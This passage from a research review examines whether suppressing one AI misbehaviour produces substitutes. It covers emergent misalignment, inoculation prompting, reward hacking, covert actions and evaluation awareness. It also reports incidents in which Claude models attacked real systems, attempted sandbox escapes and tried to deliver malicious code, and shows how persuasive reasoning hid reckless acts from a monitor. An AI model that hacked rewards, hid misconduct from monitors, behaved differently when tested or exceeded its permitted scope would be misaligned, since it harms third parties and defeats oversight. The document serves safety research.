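The rise from 10% to 32% sounds worse than it is, because the two percentages measure different things. The 10% is the share of beliefs drawn from the deceptive cluster. The 32% includes every belief with a positive signal and a negative true value, even those from the neutral cluster, whose averages are close to zero. Selection also contributes to the rise, since it favours benign and deceptive beliefs equally over neutral ones. But if the other 90% of beliefs were half benign and half neutral, and selection removed all the neutral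 ones, the deceptive cluster's expected share would grow only to 10 in 55, or 18%. The rest of the 32% would have to come from beliefs in the other clusters that meet the definition of deceptive.

Eicher then added mutation, in which offspring sometimes swap one of their beliefs for another from the common pool. Under the strongest selection, this raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96. But in the runs with mutation, true value fell slightly as selection became stronger, from −0.058 to −0.083.

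The last set of runs compared several countermeasures with a baseline. Updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs did not significantly change the score, but it reduced average true value by 0.060. Eicher suggests that this may be a temporary disruption. Improving the evaluators, so that ρ rose over time, reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but lowered the test score by 0.101. The lower score could make the measure unattractive to a company that competes on scores.

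Combining updated tests, improving evaluators and mutation worked best, reducing the deceptive share by 8.7 percentage points and raising true value by 0.122 while the test score stayed about the same. Mutation alone had raised the test score by 0.150, which may be why it did not drop in the combination. Eicher did not test the measures in pairs, so it is unclear whether the benefit requires all three.

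Several of these results follow largely from the assumptions. Eicher defines better evaluators as those with a higher ρ, so they would be expected to reduce deception. True value affects reproduction only through its correlation with the test signal, so nobody in the simulation withdraws a model for causing harm. The simulation also fixes the number of beliefs per model, so a belief that disappears always leaves a place for another. This assumes that beliefs compete for places, but it is unclear whether they do in real models.

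The advantage of combining measures was less predictable, but its size depends on invented numbers. Eicher used no data from real models and did not measure whether suppressing one misbehaviour made another more common, so the simulation gives no estimate of p. Its practical lesson is that a forecaster needs separate evidence of how well a test score tracks real harm.

### "Persona Parasitology" and its predictions

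In April 2025, some users of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, began reporting that they had "awakened" their AI. Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes these "Spiral Personas", characters the model adopted in long conversations. Users posted prompts that could bring out similar personas in other people's chats. Lopez suspected that almost any model would produce one for a user who tried, but found that GPT-4o was nearly the only model to do so spontaneously.

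In *Persona Parasitology* (February 2026), Douglas asks what the study of parasites would predict about AI personas. Douglas argues that the parasite is the copied pattern of text, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could therefore be sincerely friendly while the pattern behind it spreads in harmful ways.

The expected harm depends on how the pattern spreads. A pattern that relies on a long private relationship can spread only while the user is well enough to keep talking, which should favour milder effects. One that spreads through training data can do more damage, because it no longer depends on the user once the text is online. This resembles the trade-off in models of virulence.

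Douglas predicts that if AI companies train against Spiral content or block it, personas will evade these measures, perhaps within months, by becoming subtler, adopting symbols that filters do not yet recognise, and moving to unmonitored channels. Lopez had already documented personas that exchanged encoded messages and discussed how to avoid human detection. Most of these changes would be analogous to vaccine escape, since the same pattern would persist in a new form. Replacement would occur if an unrelated kind of persona took over the users' attention. Douglas does not predict whether total harm would rise or fall, partly because mild cases may go uncounted.

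Douglas also set a test for late 2026, by which time distinct variants should have appeared that suit different platforms, audiences and ways of spreading. If the personas still looked much the same, that would be evidence against strong selection. The parasite analogy would be weakened if individual personas spread in several ways at once. Douglas allowed that variants might take longer to appear if few people were affected, but accepted that the analogy would then be little use for prediction. The test does not directly address suppression, because variants could appear without any countermeasures, and a company could cause personas to spread covertly before they had diversified.

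Several commenters doubted that AI misbehaviours undergo selection. One pointed out that developers produce models by adjusting weights, and that copying those weights introduces almost no errors for selection to act on. This is a good objection to treating the model as the parasite, but a weaker one if the parasite is text, which people and models alter whenever they paraphrase it. Another noted that an AI could improve a message by predicting how readers would respond, without generations of trial and error. Douglas replied that cultural evolution combines such prediction with selection, and tentatively expected selection to play a large part.

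A third commenter argued that GPT-4o had learned to produce vaguely spiritual text because receptive users rewarded it, and that the apparent spreading was mostly superficial. As evidence, the commenter said that new cases seemed to have stopped forming at scale once GPT-4o was gone. If so, the personas depended on one model's weights and few moved to other models, so removing GPT-4o suppressed them without much substitution.

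This is one reader's impression, and subtler personas would be easy to overlook. Checking it would require following people who had used Spiral Personas on GPT-4o and judging their later conversations by the effect on the user instead of by the presence of spirals. Even that would not show what happens when a company trains against a persona and keeps the model in service, because retiring GPT-4o removed the host, which is closer to culling a flock than to vaccinating it. In the same discussion, Douglas called it fortunate that GPT-4o was a closed model that its developer could shut off. No company could do that with an open-weight model that users had already downloaded.

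## Training experiments that suppressed one behaviour and measured others

Comparing a model trained with an intervention to a copy trained without it reveals changes only in the behaviours researchers test, and only on the prompts they use. In several training experiments, a small change to the prompt changed the result.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where training on one narrow fault produces broader and often worse faults that the training examples did not contain. One interpretation is that a pretrained model can imitate many characters, and that training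 on insecure code makes its usual assistant character more malicious in general.

Reducing one fault may also reduce others that arose with it. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a small number of correct examples suppressed the misalignment, even when the examples came from a different subject. The paper says this holds for emergent misalignment but not necessarily for other kinds.

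### Dilution and corrective training

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) asked whether such remedies remove the misalignment or only the part that standard tests detect. They studied three remedies: mixing the harmful examples with harmless ones, training on harmless examples afterwards, and changing the training prompts so that the bad behaviour seems acceptable. Most of their experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

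Their standard test consisted of eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" They collected 100 answers to each and had other models judge them. They then repeated the questions with a cue from the training data. For insecure code, the cue was a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to write the answer as a Python string.

The first experiment trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When 20% of the data was insecure code, misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, but with the coding prompt they reached 22.3% and 31.2%. At 90% insecure code, the standard rates were still below those limits, while the rates with the coding prompt rose to 25.0% and 43.3%. The standard test therefore gave almost no indication of how much harmful data was in the training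 data.

The cue need not be technical. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. When fish dishes made up 20% of the recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. It gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when the question about making a quick buck mentioned the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. It also scored as well as the original model on a test of truthfulness, so a developer would not have found the problem from that test either.

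Corrective training worked much better. The researchers first trained models only on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 helpful, harmless and honest conversations. After all 10,000, GPT-4o's misalignment rate on the standard questions was close to zero. With the coding prompt, the rate was about ten times as high, but still only 0.41%.

This is conditional misalignment. In the replacement formula, the standard test overstates the suppressed share, q, but no new misbehaviour has replaced the old one. Dubiński and colleagues note that the interventions often also lower the misalignment rate when the cue is present, so they may still be worth using. In the original work on emergent misalignment, GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when prompts evoked coding.

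Suppose, based on these figures, that diluting the insecure code to 20% lowers the standard rate from 20% to 0.4% and the rate with a cue from 65% to 22.3%. Based on the standard test alone, q would be 98%. If 5% of real prompts contain a cue, the overall rate falls from about 22% to 1.5%, and q is 93%. In a coding product where half the prompts contain a cue, the rate falls from 42.5% to about 11%, and q is 73%. These numbers are only illustrative, because the two sets of tests may have used different cues. They suggest that misalignment still falls considerably, and that a forecaster needs to know how often real users' prompts contain the cue.

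### Inoculation prompting

The third remedy, inoculation prompting, is named after vaccination. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. The usual explanation is that the instruction already makes the bad examples likely, so training on them changes the model's general behaviour less.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, exploits of faulty tests, and unpopular tastes in art and music. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three. On the insecure code, the researchers also tried an instruction that described writing code but did not mention the flaws, and it did not prevent the misalignment. When the instruction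 was removed after training, the models kept the narrow behaviour they had been trained on, so they still wrote insecure code.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate study also called *Inoculation Prompting*, used the method against the narrow faults themselves. One of their datasets contained maths problems in which the user's guess was always right, which could teach a model to agree with wrong guesses. In four such settings, inoculated models learned less of the bad behaviour and kept most of the useful skill, though the benefit shrank in some cases when training lasted longer. In some cases, inoculated models also complied more often with harmful requests. If a model trained on the same data without inoculation complied less, the extra compliance is a side effect of inoculation and should count towards net harm.

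Both teams measured the benefit of inoculation by testing models without the inoculation prompt. Tan and colleagues noticed that certain other prompts, such as "You write insecure code", still brought out broad misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues then found that innocent prompts could too. After inoculation with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

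The worst result came from a dataset of 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, models trained on it called themselves Hitler in 31% of replies when a question used the same formatting instruction as the 90 answers. With inoculation, seven of ten copies did so at most 1% of the time. But when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, which said to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, the rate in those seven copies rose to nearly 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back at substantial rates. Broader misalignment followed the same pattern more weakly, at 11% without inoculation, 6% with it and 13% when the prompt returned. Restoring the prompt therefore produced more misbehaviour than training without inoculation had, so a product that happened to use similar wording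 could be worse off with an inoculated model. A different inoculation prompt avoided most of this, because only very similar wording brought the persona back.

Two changes to the training data reduced misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that told it to do so. When the prompt was restored after training, 21.6% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned if another model had written the wrong trivia answers, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In the latter case, prompts that merely resembled the original had no effect. In a similar test on DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training examples cut the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Neither change is reliable, since training Qwen3-32B on its own answers did little.

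*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a newer variant that puts an invented word in the inoculation prompts and has the same weakness. Every cue that contained the word raised misalignment. Negating the prompt or replacing the word with English synonyms often raised it too, although the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

### Reward hacking in more realistic training

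Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task, for example by making a program's tests pass while the program stays broken. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with graders that could be exploited. The models learned to reward hack and also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious people and reason about harmful goals.

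The researchers then gave the models ordinary safety training based on human preferences, using chat-like prompts. Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests where the model worked as an agent. This is stronger evidence than the fish recipes that misalignment can survive in untested contexts, because the training was closer to what companies do and finding the misalignment didn't require guessing an odd cue. The remaining misalignment is hard to dismiss because agent work is a large and commercially important use. The remedy may be fairly simple, since safety training on more varied tasks was among the methods that worked.

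Inoculation prompting also worked, reducing misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train its Claude models. Dubiński and colleagues suggest reasons why it worked better in Anthropic's experiments than in their own. Anthropic's models learned from their own attempts and used written reasoning throughout, and reward hacking may be less closely associated with malice than insecure code or a Nazi persona is. Anthropic also tested the models without the inoculation prompt, so the tests might have missed misalignment that the prompt triggers.

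Independent attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on a range of other tests, but those that cheated under an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues, whose misalignment tests Jose and Stastny reused, had found no measurable benefit from inoculation on the models they tried. The benefit may therefore depend on the model or the set-up.

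Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. Tests suggested that this worked, as the model spoke well of reward hacking, applied the idea in related situations and held to it when challenged. But after reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than a model trained without the documents. Individual runs with the documents had overall misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without them, and the average was worse on all ten measures that made up the score. The documents also made the model learn to cheat sooner.

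Cheating reached nearly 100% in both groups and nothing had suppressed it, so this was not substitution. The documents were meant to break the link between reward hacking and misalignment, but Jose and Stastny suggest that they strengthened it. The experiment shows that a safety intervention can pass a thorough test of its intended effect while making other misbehaviour worse.

### Training against covert actions

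In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The models took fewer covert actions after training, but part of the drop may have occurred because they recognised the tests. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the researchers found that reasoning about being evaluated made a model less likely to take covert actions.

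Suppose, with invented numbers, that training lowers the rate of covert actions in tests from 10% to 1%. Suppose the trained model also recognises half the tests, and its rate is 0.2% in those and 1.8% in the others. If it never mistakes real work for a test, its rate in use is 1.8%. If recognising a test made no difference before training, then training reduced covert actions in use by 82%, rather than the 90% measured in tests.

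Developers cannot correct for this by discarding only the transcripts in which the model mentions a test. The same paper describes an experiment in which fine-tuning models on documents about how evaluations work made them score as safer, although the models never mentioned being evaluated. Anti-scheming training is also not the only cause, because mentions of evaluation become more common during reinforcement learning aimed purely at capability. A comparison would therefore need a control model with the same amount of ordinary training.

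### When one exploit replaced another

The clearest cases of substitution come from experiments in which a grader blocked some ways of cheating and left others open. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models on programming problems with a grader that had three known weaknesses. They used a complete set of tests, kept out of training, to check whether the programs worked. In their main run, the share of programs that passed the flawed grader rose to 86%, while the share that passed the complete tests peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%.

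When the researchers blocked some of the weaknesses, cheating shifted to whichever one still earned a reward. When they rewarded only programs that passed the complete tests, visible cheating fell, but the model could still explain how to exploit the flawed grader. Cheating rebounded quickly once they restored the flawed grader.

These exploits met the conditions for replacement. A program needs only one exploit to pass, so exploits compete, and the block covered only some of them. If the exploits do equal damage, the replacement formula gives a reduction in harm proportional to 1 − p. An experimenter could estimate p by dividing the rise in the open exploits by the fall in the blocked ones, after subtracting any changes in a control run. The result with the complete tests is more encouraging, because that grader covered every exploit and so prevented replacement, although the suppression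 lasted only while the grader was in use.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shift in simulated legal and commercial rules. The researchers built 72 rule systems in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Of these, 32 recreated real regulations as they stood before governments closed known loopholes. A model trained to maximise its outcome under the rules found about 61% of those loopholes without being told to look for them. The researchers added a rule against each successful exploit, but the model kept moving on to subtler loopholes that were harder to detect.

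The set-up made this outcome likely. Strategies that broke a new rule earned nothing, and a strategy earned full credit only if it beat the best result so far, so training kept rewarding higher scores after the easy loopholes were gone. The experiment is informative about an optimiser under constant pressure, but much less so about a model whose developer patches a fault and stops training. Liu and colleagues also used simulated outcomes, so their results are weak evidence on whether the subtler loopholes would do more damage than the obvious ones.

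Tan and colleagues give a harmless example of how competition between behaviours affects the result. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers, half in Spanish and half in French, and the model then answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they inoculated only the Spanish examples, the model answered in French. An answer is normally in a single language, and French was the only one left without an inoculation prompt, so suppressing Spanish made French more common. In another dataset, every answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. Inoculating against Spanish gave English answers, many still in capitals. An answer can be in Spanish and in capitals at the same time, so suppressing Spanish did not require capitals to replace it.

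### "Alignment backfire" in groups of agents

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports an intervention whose effect reversed direction between languages. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, simulated groups of ten AI agents in a closed facility where an authority figure became steadily more coercive over 15 turns. The number of agents given a safety instruction to refuse harmful activities and protect vulnerable people ranged from zero to ten.

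Fukui scored each conversation with an index that added private monologue and sexual content and subtracted protective speech. In English, the score fell sharply as more agents were given the safety instruction (standardised effect −1.84). In Japanese it rose (+0.77, p = 0.038), which Fukui calls "alignment backfire". A larger study of 16 languages found the expected improvement in eight, and either no effect or a worsening in the other eight. In a third study, Fukui tried to counter the problem by telling agents to act as individuals, but those agents became its main source.

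These results have little bearing on training, because the intervention was a system prompt and no weights changed. The instruction was also in English even when the agents spoke another language, so the language effect may partly reflect that mismatch. When Fukui repeated the comparison on three model families, the improvement in English appeared in all of them, but the Japanese reversal appeared only in some models. Fukui proposes that culture helps explain the pattern, but the correlation with a measure of deference to authority is weak evidence for this (r = 0.47, p = 0.064).

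The scores also come from keyword counts, which miss indirect language and cannot distinguish an agent that describes abuse to object to it from one that takes part. A second index, which Fukui interprets as a gap between safe talk and behaviour, rose in 15 of the 16 languages. But that index includes protective speech, so telling agents to speak protectively will tend to raise it whatever else they do. The study is a good reason to test interventions in more than one language, but it does not establish that safety training generally produces a hidden substitute for the behaviour it suppresses.

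### Evidence for cross-protection

The largest experiment on cross-protection comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote synthetic conversations that tested 15 good traits, such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 subject areas. They replaced 5% of a model's normal reinforcement learning with these conversations, graded for the traits, and compared that model with one that had the same amount of training without them.

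The treated model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, which covered deception, reward hacking, safety, health and other areas. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant, and the other 20 evaluations showed no clear change. Measuring a wider range of behaviours therefore showed far more cross-protection than harm, but also a few declines that an average would hide.

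A second model, trained only on health conversations, still did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. For example, it avoided reward hacking on impossible coding tasks 40.0% of the time, compared with 13.6% for the control. A third model trained on the full set of conversations, but its grader rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, so the benefit probably did not come from the subject matter alone.

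Some of the gain came from refusing more requests. The treated model refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment evaluations, up from 13.2%. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, or about 12,000 more per million conversations. An unnecessary refusal is usually a mild harm, but it can send a user elsewhere. The extra refusals don't explain the whole improvement, because the treated model was still better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers compared only prompts that both models answered.

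Test recognition is harder to rule out. As a partial check, Jagadeesh and colleagues examined the 16 evaluations built from real user traffic. The treated model did better on 14 of them, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. The overall average implies a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37 evaluations. The two groups cover different behaviours, so test recognition may not be the cause of the gap. Still, a forecaster studying ordinary use should start from the 3.6-point gain.

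The treated model also resisted some attempts to make it misbehave. Prompting for a bad medical adviser lowered its average health score from 0.455 to 0.336, while the control's fell from 0.395 to 0.144. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, its scores on general alignment tests fell much less than an earlier model's did. The earlier model had not been through reinforcement learning, so Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any large amount of such training might have had this effect.

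If many misbehaviours had a single common cause, suppressing one should reliably reduce the rest. The evidence for a common cause is modest. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average rank correlation of about 0.11. One shared factor explained 28% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% expected by chance. Some behaviours do move together, but a model's improvement on one evaluation is a poor predictor of how it will do on another picked at random.

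Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, looked for shared causes of different behaviours inside six models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. For each behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request or flattering the user, they identified a small set of directions in the model's internal activity. Removing those directions often affected other behaviours about as much as the targeted one.

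The effects were also uneven. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the directions for refusing deceptive requests affected many other refusals, while removing those for refusing sexual content had a narrower effect. Overlap between two sets of directions showed where side effects were possible, but not their strength. Directions closely tied to the final decision to refuse or comply tended to have wider effects.

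Suppressing one behaviour could also shift others that share its direction, producing cross-protection if they decrease or new harm if they increase. Sharma and colleagues mostly compared kinds of refusal, which may overlap more than fabrication and omission do. They also edited the activity of finished models, whereas training might change the weights in ways that avoid these side effects. Their work is more useful for identifying which behaviours to retest after an intervention than for forecasting the result.

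### Which experiments could detect a substitute

| Intervention | What else the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution, corrective training and inoculation (Dubiński and colleagues) | Broad misalignment, with and without cues | Survival in untested contexts |
| Safety training after reward hacking (MacDiarmid and colleagues) | Chat and agent tasks | Survival in agent tasks |
| Training against covert actions (OpenAI and Apollo Research) | Effect of reasoning about evaluation | Real suppression hard to separate from test recognition |
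| Blocking some exploits (Beigi and colleagues) | The remaining exploits | Substitution |
| Patching loopholes (Liu and colleagues) | Later loopholes | Substitution |
| Inoculation prompt during reward hacking (Jose and Stastny) | Ten measures of misalignment | Cross-protection |
| Rewarding good traits (Jagadeesh and colleagues) | 53 evaluations | Mostly cross-protection, no clear change on 20, decline on three |

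Only the last two experiments combined a matched control with many separate measures of other behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues gave each answer a general alignment score, which can show that misalignment persists but not that one kind has replaced another. Beigi and colleagues could see a shift between exploits because they knew all three in advance. A fourth, unknown exploit would have been harder to notice, though a low score on the complete tests would have shown that something was wrong.

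Even the OpenAI experiment was not designed to find misbehaviours that replace a suppressed one. It rewarded many good traits at once, which leaves fewer misbehaviours unaddressed than penalising a single fault would. Its results are therefore weak evidence about narrow interventions such as the penalty on fabricated test reports. A more direct test would penalise only fabrication, on tasks where omission still earns a high score, and count each fault separately in copies of the model trained with and without the penalty.

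A long list of evaluations can also miss the situations that matter. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 small models with simulated users, half of whom were susceptible, meaning they rewarded answers that pleased them in the short run. Models could learn to give these users harmful encouragement while advising the others properly. Most existing safety benchmarks did not predict which models would do this. Flattery scores predicted it in one setting, where the model had to infer from a user's writing whether the user wanted approval. Larger models exploited susceptible users less as life coaches but more when giving general advice, so results from one setting did not carry over to the other.

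Two further experiments address gaps in the earlier ones. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) compares how inoculated models behave without the inoculation prompt, with it restored, and with a paraphrase of it. It also includes a variant trained to answer as if the prompt were absent. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) tests whether suppression lasts by training the model again, either on the data that first caused the misbehaviour or on ordinary reasoning problems. Retraining on ordinary problems is especially relevant to developers, who routinely keep training a model after correcting a fault.

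Sample size limits how well all of these designs can detect rare misbehaviours. If 800 independent answers contain no example of a misbehaviour, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 270, at the usual 95% confidence level. Answers to the same eight questions are not independent, so the real upper limit is higher. The English swab survey may also have missed serotypes 8 and 12F because its sample was too small.

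## What successive deployed models show

When a developer releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, which reports the model's results on safety tests. These tests change too often for a forecaster to compare successive cards and see whether one misbehaviour became rarer while another became more common. For example, Anthropic added three scenarios to its standard pre-release tests after a series of incidents in 2026, so its earlier cards contain no comparable figures. The company's investigation of those incidents is more useful because it applied the same tests to eight Anthropic models.

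### Incidents that pre-release tests did not predict

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, which ask a model to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target. Each model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models were an early version of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model.

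In July, Anthropic said that the models apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September, it thought that their reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion. The evidence was strongest for Mythos 5. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly concluded that the evidence came from real systems only 1% of the time.

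The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with changes. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to write that its target might be real, but barely affected what it did. It abandoned its original plan only when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder was the latest message, but only 40% when the reminder was three turns old.

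Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness, and notes that earlier system cards had described milder forms of both. For instance, Claude Fable 5 had justified fixing prices in a simulated business even though it had described the practice as unethical. The incidents are poor evidence that a new misbehaviour had replaced an old one, because known faults were more severe in a situation that Anthropic had never tested. That situation was an exercise that seemed real in some ways but not in others, and had no permitted solution.

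Biased reasoning can also hide recklessness from monitoring software. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, flagged about 1% of what Mythos 5 did in the incident. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. This monitor could therefore record fewer reckless acts by a later model that committed just as many but justified them more persuasively.

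### The same tests on eight models

Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents to compare its models. In the first test, models could solve a capture-the-flag exercise only by going outside the permitted scope. The researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. The second test used coding tasks that a model could not finish without crossing the boundary of its sandbox, the restricted environment it runs in.

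| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, attempted escapes fell from 56% to 35% while severely harmful actions rose from 21% to 39%. The two tests used different tasks, and making one fault less likely on one prompt does not free up probability for another fault on a different prompt, so these results are weak evidence of replacement even though they look like it. From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, both rates fell, which looks like cross-protection. We can't tell what caused either pattern from these comparisons.

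A third test scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. Models from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.8 averaged about 4.5 to 5.9, Mythos 5 averaged about 4, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged less than 2. Mythos Preview, which came before Mythos 5, averaged about 2.4, so the decline was not steady.

The ranking also depends on the situation. Anthropic replayed the real incidents up to a harmful step and let other models take the next turn. In the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 always declined to proceed, while Mythos 5 declined about 23% of the time. In the research model's incident, Opus 5 almost never declined, although the older Opus 4.6 did so about 85% of the time. A forecaster who saw only one of these replays could conclude that Opus 5 was much better or much worse than its predecessors, depending on which replay it was.

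Anthropic warns against taking the percentages as rates of misbehaviour in ordinary use. An automated auditor tried to provoke misbehaviour, and nobody knows how often real users create similar conditions. The scenarios may also have been recognisable as simulations. Whenever a model took a severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag test, its reasoning correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake.

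### The UK institute's replay

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, had a separate incident in July 2026 after deliberately giving Mythos 5 internet access for a capture-the-flag exercise. In the worst run, the model tried to get malicious code accepted into a real person's software project. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

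Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, resumed the worst run from a summary of the model's earlier work, using simulated tools. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, such as that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

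Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently continued after giving the right answer to a direct question. The gap between their answers and their behaviour depended on how the question was worded, but it suggests that safety tests that only ask a model what it would do may be misleading. Opus 5.5, a newer Claude model, did not attack in any of the replays.

The researchers then built 100 simulated exercises to see how often eight models would try to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also read the models' reasoning to find out why the models had stopped short of doing so in other runs.

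| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

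The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of space for text in 153 of 200 runs. The fall from Mythos 5 to the later Claude models is far too large to be chance. However, the later models were also much more likely to recognise the exercises as alignment tests, which check whether a model keeps to its developer's intentions and limits. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs.

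### Real improvement or better recognition

The newer models may have become less willing to attack, or only better at noticing when researchers are testing them for this. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as a disagreement between Anthropic and the institute. In its September assessment, Anthropic attributed the improvement largely to changes in training. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute it to better alignment. They found that models that suspected an alignment test generally did not attack, which they think may partly explain Opus 5.5's good record.

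Anthropic's best evidence comes from an experiment on Mythos 5's training. The company trained two versions, one with and one without exercises in which a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting this. The version trained without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now regards leaving out the exercises as a mistake.

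In a follow-up, researchers took a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved midway through reinforcement learning, and trained it with a broader set of these exercises. Its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to about 2.8. The released model, which came from the same checkpoint, averaged about 4.1. Because both models started with the same weights, comparing them gives much better evidence about the effect of training than comparing two separate products. But the comparison covers only 12 scenarios, each run five times, and the retrained model might also have become better at recognising them as tests.

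Test recognition is also unlikely to explain the whole improvement. If Mythos 5.1 never attacked when it recognised a test, and otherwise attacked 60% of the time, as Mythos 5 did, it would have to recognise 99.5% of the exercises to reach an overall rate of 0.3%. On the same assumptions, Opus 5 would have to recognise about 98%. Such high rates are possible, especially if models do not always mention that they recognise a test, but a model that missed one test in ten would attack in 6% of runs.

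A model that infers its surroundings are simulated may attack because it expects no real victims, which makes the test overstate the danger. The test may also understate the danger if a model recognises that researchers are testing its alignment and holds back. Anthropic found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that they were in a simulation, and were less likely to take severe actions even when they did. This is evidence of real improvement, but it does not rule out that the two models held back because they recognised an alignment test.

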